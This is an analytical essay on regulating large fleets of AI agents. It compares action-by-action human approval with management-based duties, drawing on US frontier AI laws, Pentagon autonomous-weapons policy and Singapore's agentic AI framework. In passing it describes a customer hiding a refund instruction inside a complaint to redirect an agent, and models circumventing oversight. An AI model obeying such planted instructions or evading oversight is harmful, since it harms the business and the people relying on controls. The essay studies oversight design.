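Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and producing results, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. A technology-based rule specifies what the organisation does. It might require every retailer to hold refunds for ten minutes. A performance-based rule specifies the result. It might require that no more than one refund in 1,000 is wrong, but let the retailer decide how to achieve this. A management-based rule applies to planning. The retailer must work out how its agents could harm people, choose controls and keep records for an inspector. It must usually carry out its plan too, though a Massachusetts law makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them follow the plan.

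Technology-based rules suit firms that work in similar ways with stable technology, because the regulator can find a good method once and require all of them to use it. Performance-based rules suit cases where the regulator can easily measure results. If firms vary widely and results are hard to measure, the regulator doesn't know which method to prescribe and can't easily tell whether it worked. Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation makes most sense in such cases, because it is easier for a firm than for the regulator to find out which methods work.

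US law requires meat inspectors to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", but they can't reliably detect bacteria that way, and faster production put more demands on their time. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture also required plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant must list what could contaminate the meat at each stage, find the points where it can control each hazard, set a limit there (such as a minimum cooking temperature), check regularly that the limit is met, and correct the cause whenever a batch falls outside it.

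Like the inspector, the supervisor who approves 600 actions an hour has too little time, and some faults don't show in a single action. But the department kept its inspectors and also tested meat for salmonella, so the example supports adding duties to manage the system more than it supports dropping individual checks.

Organisations use agents in very different ways, and vendors often replace the models inside them, so technology-based rules would probably become outdated quickly. How hard the results are to measure depends on the work. An inspector could check 1,000 of the retailer's refund decisions and count the mistakes, so a maximum error rate might be simpler and stricter than a duty to plan. Sampling works badly for rare events, such as a leak of medical details, because a sample may not include any.

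### Why a firm might not plan

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's incentives as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, *Cp*, without knowing what it will find. Once it has a plan, it knows the payoff *M* from carrying it out and decides whether to do so. *M* is negative if the controls cost the firm more than they save. The regulator can set an expected penalty *P1* for not planning and another, *P2*, for planning but not implementing the plan.

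Suppose a hazard analysis costing the retailer 20,000 euros would show that new controls costing 100,000 euros would save the retailer 40,000 and its customers 150,000. The analysis and controls are worth having, because together they cost 120,000 euros and prevent losses of 190,000. But the retailer's own payoff *M* from the controls is 40,000 − 100,000 = −60,000 euros, so it will carry out the plan only if *P2* is above 60,000. If it foresees this, it will pay for the analysis only if *P1* is above 80,000, the 20,000 for the analysis plus the 60,000 loss on the controls. A regulator that catches one offender in ten would need fines of more than 600,000 euros for not carrying out the plan and more than 800,000 for skipping the analysis.

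Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably a firm that needs pressure at both stages. If the regulator punishes a firm only for failing to follow its plan, the firm has a reason to plan less or to hide findings that would be expensive to act on.

### Leashes instead of guardrails

Two decades later, Coglianese and Crum applied this theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They use "guardrail" for a fixed rule that bans a technology, dictates its design or specifies what it must achieve. They argue that a regulator must know the right approach before fixing it in a rule, and that AI has too many uses, which change too quickly, for a regulator to know this. For example, a regulator might forbid developers to use race as a variable. A model could still discriminate through postcodes, and the ban might stop its developers from checking whether it does.

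A leash leaves the AI room to move but requires people to oversee it. Managers and engineers would have to keep looking for new risks while they train, test and use a system. Coglianese and Crum suggest that people could audit the system and disclose information about it, contribute expert knowledge to its training, or work alongside it and respond to its alerts. A firm can do this without a person approving every action.

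One of their examples shows the danger of relying on a person to step in at the last moment. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't tell what she was, and the human driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Nobody can know whether it would have, but reviewers would have had far more time to think than the driver did.

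The leash metaphor is less reassuring for a fleet, because one person can control one dog on a leash but not 50. The retailer would have to rely on the limits its engineers set and the decisions its manager makes, as well as the supervisor's control.

Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. A regulator might require chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line, and an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. They report that laws on how firms manage risks have reduced pollution and foodborne illness, but they expect some firms to write plans only for show, so they want regulators or third parties to audit them.

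### The argument from scale

Coglianese and Crum argue mainly from the variety of AI systems. For fleets, a supporter of system-level duties can also argue from the number of actions:

1. A large enough fleet takes more actions than its reviewers can properly consider.
2. A rushed approval protects nobody.
3. Many harms come from how an organisation configures its agents, what it permits them to do and what it rewards.
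4. The law should therefore attach duties to those choices, not to the approval of each action.

The retailer's supervisor can properly review only 60 of the 600 actions that arrive in an hour, so the fleet is large enough for the argument to apply. If she has to approve all 600, she has six seconds for each. Such rushed approvals still give some protection, since she can spot a refund of 84,000 euros in that time, and the log of her approvals may later help a customer in court. But the argument requires only that rushed approvals protect few people and use up money that could pay for better safeguards.

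Some good examples support the claim about configuration. As Coglianese and Crum recount, Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men because it had learned from past applications, most of which came from men. A recruiter approving its recommendations one at a time might not have noticed the bias, because each candidate would have seemed plausible. Permissions matter because an agent can delete accounts only if somebody has given it the ability to do so. Incentives matter too. If the manager's bonus depends on keeping refunds low, she may have the agents adjusted to refuse doubtful claims, and each refusal will look defensible by itself.

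These examples don't show how common such harms are compared with isolated mistakes. For example, an agent might refuse a refund because the courier left a parcel at the customer's old address. The retailer could have configured the system to prevent this only if somebody had foreseen it, but a supervisor who reads the file can correct the mistake even if nobody did.

### What the retailer would have to do

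Under a law that imposed management duties on anyone running a large fleet of agents, a retailer would start with a hazard analysis. It would follow a complaint through the fleet, much as a meat plant follows a carcass, and list what could go wrong at each step as an agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides, pays and sends an email. A customer might hide an instruction in the complaint telling the agent to refund 900 euros, or two agents might pay the same claim. Payment is a good control point because the payment system can reject a second refund for the same order whatever the agents have decided.

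The analysis would lead to permission limits. An agent that reorders stock doesn't need access to customers' files. A cap of 200 euros on each refund limits the damage from a single mistake, but if all 50 agents went wrong for ten minutes, they could still pay out 20,000 euros in 100 refunds. If ordinary refunds come to 3,000 euros an hour, a limit of 5,000 an hour for the whole fleet would cut the possible loss to 5,000 without interrupting normal work.

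Before release, the retailer would test the agents on old complaints against a pass mark set in advance. If they handled 300 complaints without a serious error, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1%. At 600 actions an hour, that could still mean nearly six serious errors an hour. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 tests without a serious error, and would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model. Even then, new complaints might not resemble the old ones.

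Once the fleet was running, the supervisor would respond to alerts and review a random sample of actions. Reviewing 20 actions an hour would take her 20 minutes of each hour and cover 160 actions in an eight-hour day. If 2% of actions were wrong, she would find about three mistakes a day. The manager would then know roughly how often the agents were wrong, but customers whose cases were not sampled would benefit only if the retailer corrected the cause and looked for other people affected.

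The retailer would have to report serious incidents to a regulator within a fixed time, so the regulator could warn other companies using the same agents. Once a year, an outside auditor would check that the controls worked, preferably by attempting a 900-euro refund rather than reading the refund policy.

Finally, a named officer would have the power to halt the fleet without asking the sales director, and her pay wouldn't depend on how many complaints the agents settled. She would also need written procedures for halting and restarting the fleet, because some agents will be halfway through a task when she halts them. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires chemical plants to have instructions for emergency shutdowns and for restarting after them.

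The retailer could still require human approval for some actions, but it would have to show that this approval caught errors the other controls missed. Green would require a government agency to provide similar evidence and to get democratic approval for the whole arrangement.

### Laws that already work this way

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, adopt measures against them, and test the system against criteria set beforehand. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The provider must also record which managers and staff are responsible for what.

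These duties come on top of the human oversight in Article 14, so under the AI Act a provider needs both good management and a capable overseer. But Articles 9 and 17 apply to providers, so if the retailer used its agents for hiring, the company that sold them would have to run the risk management process, while the retailer would have the lighter duties of a deployer.

In the United States, three states have imposed management duties on companies that train the most powerful models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Developers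 must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months. This requirement could cover a fleet of research agents inside an AI company. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. An earlier version of the Californian bill required yearly audits, but only from 2030, because the California State Assembly wanted to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

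Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls, including how it has appointed and empowered the senior staff responsible. That assessment is close to a check on the named officer in the retailer's fleet. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It must also report critical incidents within 72 hours.

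Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, compared it with securities law, because Illinois would not decide which models are good or bad. Both descriptions seem fair. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps its promises, but a developer that promises little can easily comply. Coglianese and Lazer had warned that if a regulator can't evaluate firms' planning, firms will choose the plans that cost them least.

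The fines may also be too low. A developer that breaks its own framework faces at most a million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one. If it saved ten million by skipping a control, it would still be at least nine million ahead after the fine for a first violation, unless the publicity drove customers away.

The Illinois and Californian laws also depend on an idea from action-level oversight. A cyberattack or theft by a model counts towards catastrophic risk if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer might therefore argue that this clause doesn't cover an attack that an employee approved with a hurried click, although a separate clause covers models that evade control. Courts may have to decide when an approval is meaningful, even under laws about how organisations manage their systems.

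None of these state laws covers the retailer, because they apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, though analysts expect more than 200 by 2030. Other legislators are considering audits too. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license auditors of large frontier developers, and a Virginia law ordering a study of a similar scheme.

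The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies the same idea voluntarily. The heads of six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In Coglianese and Lazer's model, *P1* and *P2* are both zero under a voluntary scheme, so the companies can be expected to plan and carry out controls only where they gain from doing so, though that gain may include a good reputation.

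### The size of the fleet is a choice

The 600 actions an hour in the argument from scale result from the retailer's decision to run 50 agents under one supervisor, and it could still use fewer agents or more reviewers. When full review fails at this scale, system-level controls may be the best protection left, but that doesn't make them good enough.

Supporters of large fleets can reply that keeping fleets small can also harm people. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to compare an AI tool's mistakes with those of the people who would otherwise do the work, and note that AI can find signs of cancer that trained radiologists miss. If a hospital let the software read only as many scans as its radiologists could recheck, some patients might learn of their tumours too late.

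We can make the same comparison for the retailer if we assume that 2% of the agents' actions are wrong, each mistake costs a customer 50 euros, system-level controls prevent a third of the mistakes, and a careful reviewer catches half. With 50 agents and system-level controls, customers lose 400 euros an hour. With five agents and full review, they lose only 30, but employees must do the other 540 actions. If employees get 1% of those wrong, customers lose another 270 euros, for a total of 300, so the small fleet is slightly safer. If employees get 3% wrong, the total is 840 euros, more than twice the loss with the large fleet. The two arrangements are equally safe when employees get about 1.4% wrong.

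At five minutes each, the 540 actions would also require 45 employees, who would cost 1,350 euros an hour at 30 euros each. Even if the employees got only 1% wrong, this would save the retailer's customers only 100 euros an hour, which few people would think worth the expense. But if each mistake cost somebody 5,000 euros, as a wrongly refused benefit might, the smaller fleet would prevent 10,000 euros of losses an hour. The reply from forgone benefits is therefore persuasive for refunds but much less so for serious decisions that employees already make well.

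Another reply is that competition leaves a company no real choice, but legislators can set the same limit for every company, as they can with approvals. Rivals abroad make this harder, but a law can cover anyone who serves a given market. The three state laws, for example, apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, as Crowell & Moring note. Competition also undermines system-level duties, because hazard analyses and 30,000 tests cost money, and a company with careless rivals will be tempted to do only what its auditor checks. So competition is a good reason to make the rules binding, but it doesn't favour management duties over approvals.

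A management-based law could also make the retailer justify the size of its fleet. The retailer might plant faulty actions in trials with ten, 20 and 50 agents, and record how many the supervisor finds and how quickly. If she finds most of the serious faults with 20 agents but not 50, the retailer would have to keep to 20 agents, hire more supervisors, or prove that other controls catch the rest. The regulator would still have to decide how many missed faults are acceptable, because the retailer saves money by setting that number too high.

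## The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense has applied system-level oversight to weapons that choose their own targets. The directive resembles management-based regulation because the armed services must plan, test and document their controls, but the regulator and the regulated belong to the same organisation. The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

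### Judgment without approval of each shot

This requirement concerns a weapon's design and leaves open when people must exercise judgment. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains in its primer on the policy that people can exercise judgment over the use of force through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

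Suppose a ship's captain expects a missile attack. She switches on an automatic gun for 20 minutes and restricts it to objects that fly straight at the ship faster than any airliner. The gun destroys six missiles. She didn't approve the individual shots, but she chose the weapon, the period and the kind of target, and had time to think about each choice. On the US reading, that can be an appropriate level of human judgment. It might not be if friendly fighter jets were due back in the same 20 minutes, since they can fly as fast as some missiles.

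### Three classes of weapon

How much review a weapon needs depends mainly on who selects its targets.

| Class | Who selects the targets | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not needed if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Needed, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as some jamming) against equipment |

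Even a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need a person's approval for every hit. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of 12 enemy tanks, and fire 12 munitions at it without assigning a tank to each one. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, because the operator wouldn't know which tanks the weapon would find. Similarly, the retailer's supervisor knows whom she is paying if she approves refunds for 40 named customers in one click, but not if she approves refunds for anyone whose parcel is late.

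An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is on-the-loop oversight in the military sense, where the operator can override the weapon live. It is better at stopping a long series of shots than at preventing a single bad one.

### Two reviews with testing in between

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, when full engineering work begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it can't, stop or ask an operator for more input. At this stage the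 officials see a preliminary legal review and a test plan.

Engineers then verify the hardware and software, and testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. They also look for behaviour nobody anticipated. Meanwhile, the armed service that wants the weapon writes doctrine for its use and trains operators. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

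The second review comes before fielding, or operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials now check results instead of plans. They need evidence that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the finished weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will monitor changes in how and where troops use it. They also need a completed legal review.

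Later changes to the software require more testing. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive sets no maximum error rate, and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

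### Exemptions where people are too slow

Operator-supervised weapons don't need the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. If 40 missiles arrive within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only 12 before the last one lands, and the other 28 get through unless the weapon can fire by itself.

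The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Testing and training requirements still apply, as do the weapon's ordinary purchasing approvals. The department therefore accepts less human involvement in each shot in exchange for limits on what the weapon may attack and why. But a crewed aircraft presumably counts as materiel, so the exemption can include weapons that kill people by mistake.

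### The Patriot losses of 2003

A friendly-fire incident nine years before the first directive shows how this can happen. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery, which can shoot down both missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery. The jet didn't answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

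On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. The crew readied their launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order.

The first crew decided to fire, while the second only supervised the system. Neither arrangement helped, because both crews relied on the system's mistaken information about what was in the sky. Requiring the second crew's approval before firing would have helped only if they had doubted that information. A person supervising a fleet of agents has the same problem when she sees only the agents' summaries of their work.

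The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, so if each could have tracked every flight, there were 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Even an error rate below one in a million would then produce a death or two. The board wanted changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

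This suggests that system-level controls can't simply replace attention to individual actions. But most of the changes the board wanted were to the system. Looking longer at the same wrong symbol would have helped little without better identification equipment and a link to other radars, which the first battery lacked.

Under the current directive, a weapon used like the Patriot would usually be exempt from senior review. Senior officials would then not specifically check the risks to non-targets, although testers must still look for unintended engagements. The Patriot losses suggest that this exemption is too broad for crowded airspace.

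### Hacking agents and targeting software

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so a fleet of military agents that broke into enemy networks would need neither of the two reviews, though other rules govern cyber operations. Such a fleet's work might be the closest military counterpart to the work of the agents discussed here.

The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which arguably leaves out software that only recommends targets to people. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many people presumably shared the work. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that outdated data reportedly listed as a military facility. Whatever part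 software played in that strike, a person who approves a target can't correct a false label without seeing newer information.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" already appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes an official who described the 2023 text as "a clarification, not a major change", and the department said it had to reissue its directives periodically anyway. Some of the smaller changes in the 2023 text still matter.

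In 2012 the department wrote that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work as expected, but in 2023 it changed this to say that they will provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more accurate, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war, but it gives reviewers more discretion over how much testing is enough.

The 2012 exemption for supervised defence excluded weapons that select humans as targets. In 2023 the department limited the exemption to weapons that target materiel, which has much the same effect, but it added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also dropped a rule that a drone with semi-autonomous weapons must not choose new targets after losing its radio link. A drone designed to do so would now have an autonomous mode, so it would normally still need senior review.

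The 2023 directive broadened the urgent-need waiver. In 2012, the waiver couldn't remove the requirement for a legal review. Now it can cover the entire senior review, including the officials' check that the legal review is complete, although the armed services have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews. But the 2023 directive also has stricter rules for monitoring weapons after they are fielded, and it requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which is that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

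### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons generally prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", which the British advocacy group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group wanted such control over each attack, with the people launching it able to understand the weapon and the area where it will strike, intervene in time, and be held accountable for the result.

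This standard needn't require approval of every shot either, because in the law of war one attack can include many shots. The captain who ran her gun for 20 minutes might meet the standard. The difference is clearer with a weapon that searches a province for ten days and destroys any truck of a certain model. The person launching it couldn't know who would be standing near each truck, so on most accounts they would lack meaningful control over the attacks.

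Under the US directive, reviewers check whether the weapon keeps to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that operates for ten days across a whole province passes that check if the commander intends it to. Reviewers could still decide that the level of human judgment was inappropriate, and the commander would still have to obey the law of war, but the directive sets no limit on how much a single decision can cover.

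At the UN talks in 2018, US officials argued that the aim should be for weapons to carry out their commanders' intentions, and that manual control is only one way to do this. They have a point, since a guided missile can hit the intended building more reliably than a bomb that a pilot aims by eye. "Meaningful" is also no clearer than "appropriate", as Ben Green found when he looked for a definition in policies on government algorithms. The campaigners' phrase is stronger mainly because the words around it tie control to a particular attack. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon's phrase falls well short of what the campaigners want.

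### The policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, reported that it describes current systems as "human in the loop" because a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon.

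Pentagon officials responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. One told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That misdescribes the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The official may have counted the decision to activate the weapon as being in the loop, but by that standard nearly any weapon that a person switches on has a human in the loop.

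On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. It calls for AI that is "controllable" but doesn't repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, so a weapon could meet the definition with on-the-loop oversight alone.

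A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He worried that it might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgment, leading to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an allied country would stop hosting US forces. He asked six questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting software as well as by weapons, and requested answers by 26 June.

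Congress was already working on its own law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write both the phrase and the senior review into law, so the department could no longer drop them by itself. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

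Hegseth then turned to buying and organising such weapons. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November set deadlines for career fields, talks with Congress and choosing a commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

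By early December, three months after the president's deadline, no public report had confirmed a reissued directive. The committees' leaders were still negotiating a common text of the defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Eastland wrote in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the final package could appear within days. Until it does, nobody can assume that the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons will become law.

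### Is "appropriate" flexible or empty?

The word "appropriate" lets the department apply one policy to weapons that need very different kinds of supervision. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make sense for a planned strike on a house, but it would leave a ship defenceless against 40 missiles. A rule loose enough for the ship would do little to protect the people in the house. With a flexible standard, reviewers can require a person's approval for the strike and accept monitoring for the ship's gun.

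Flexibility also helps a policy last. The phrase has stayed in Pentagon policy since 2012, through several changes of president. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. Republican senator Mike Rounds told the same outlet that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also prefers updating the definitions to replacing them.

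Critics can reply that a standard this flexible rules out almost nothing. As Liang notes, the phrase has never had a clear definition. The people who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon, and the directive doesn't require them to publish what they approve or refuse. The Senate's draft doesn't specify what human judgment would involve either. If the same words can describe both a person approving each strike and a commander sending out a weapon for ten days, a soldier or a citizen can learn very little from them about who will decide what.

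The critics are largely right about the phrase, but the directive as a whole isn't empty. Under the detailed requirements around the phrase, a weapon could fail the second review because its screen doesn't show what the system is about to do, or because engineers can't correct it quickly. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the phrase into a law on software agents without adding similarly specific duties. A retailer could claim that its supervisor exercises "appropriate" judgment over 600 actions an hour, and nobody could refute it.

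Horowitz wants Congress to establish by law that humans are central to decisions about using force. A law would protect the principle from policy changes inside the Pentagon, but a court or an inspector would still need to know what the principle requires.

### What shorter testing would weaken

Much of the mechanism depends on tests. Cutting them would weaken it even if the classes of weapon, the exclusion of cyberspace and the requirement for senior officials to sign stayed in place. Those officials can judge a weapon's reliability, its risk to bystanders and its resistance to enemy tricks only from test evidence. Operators also learn a weapon's limitations largely from test results, so poor tests lead to poor training. A limit on time and area protects people only if somebody has checked that the weapon obeys it when an enemy jams its navigation.

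As with the retailer's test complaints, 300 realistic engagements without a mistake would show that a weapon's error rate is below about 1%. If a deadline cuts the trials to 30, the same perfect record shows only that the rate is below about 10%. The reviewers could approve the weapon in either case, because the directive requires "sufficient confidence" without giving a figure. Simulations can supply many more trials cheaply, but they include only the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

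The Pentagon has already shortened the process for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 under which legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials must use test results that another part of the government has already accepted, and should grant interim approval when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of waiting, which is reasonable, since troops without a working defence may die while they wait for approval.

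But many automatic counter-drone weapons would probably qualify for the exemption for supervised defence, so they would never reach the senior officials. Most of the remaining protection for these weapons comes from ordinary testing and from the safety and legal reviews, and the memo speeds up both. Reusing another unit's results is sensible if the conditions are similar, but a test in an empty desert provides little assurance about a base beside an airport. The Patriot losses happened because the sky contained far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

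The Senate's draft would make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. This isn't unusual, since the existing services already run their own tests, but a command under pressure to field weapons quickly needs an independent office strong enough to challenge its results.

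Monitoring systems after deployment could catch some of what shorter tests miss, but a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, gives some reason to doubt that it will. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials from three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the division that helps staff apply the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

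## The case for assigning the tier by the consequence of the action

Supporters of a mixed approach want people to approve the few actions by software agents that could do serious or lasting harm, monitor the many that probably couldn't, and keep command of the whole system. A warship's crew can divide work in a similar way, letting an automatic gun shoot down missiles by itself while a commander approves each planned strike on a building. The retailer's supervisor can properly review about 60 of the 600 actions that arrive in an hour, so on this view the important question is which actions the supervisor should review.

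The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a detailed public version of this approach. IMDA launched it in January and revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented. The agency accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale, and asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that require a person's approval. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

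### How to sort actions

IMDA lists many risk factors, but four properties do most of the work in sorting single actions: reversibility, reach, value and novelty.

An action is reversible if somebody can undo both the action and its effects. Some actions look easier to undo than they are. If one of the retailer's agents orders 4,000 kettles instead of 400, deleting the order from the retailer's database doesn't cancel the contract with the supplier.

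Reach is the number of people, records or systems that one action can affect. Correcting a customer's address affects one person, while rewriting the refusal letter that all 50 agents use affects everyone whose claim they later refuse. Value is what someone stands to lose if the action is wrong, whether or not it is money.

Novelty is how far an action departs from an agent's usual behaviour. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. Novelty isn't itself a consequence, since an unusual action may be harmless. But past tests and audits provide little evidence about actions unlike any the agent has taken before, so a person has more reason to check them.

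One bad score should be enough to move an action into a stricter class, because averaging the four scores can hide it. An email that sends one customer's medical details to the wrong supplier is routine, affects one person and costs the retailer nothing at first, so its average would be low.

### One company's classes

Dayos, a Singapore-based software company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. For these, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a selection. For the next 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses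 the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

The lowest tier shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but an impostor who requests one will confirm the agent's proposal and may copy a mailbox before the next audit. Resetting the password again wouldn't undo the copying, so a company also has to consider what somebody could do before it notices the mistake.

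If nobody can realistically review a dangerous action, the agent shouldn't take it, but a company in a hurry might conclude that the agent should act without review. Dayos chose the cautious option for its riskiest requests.

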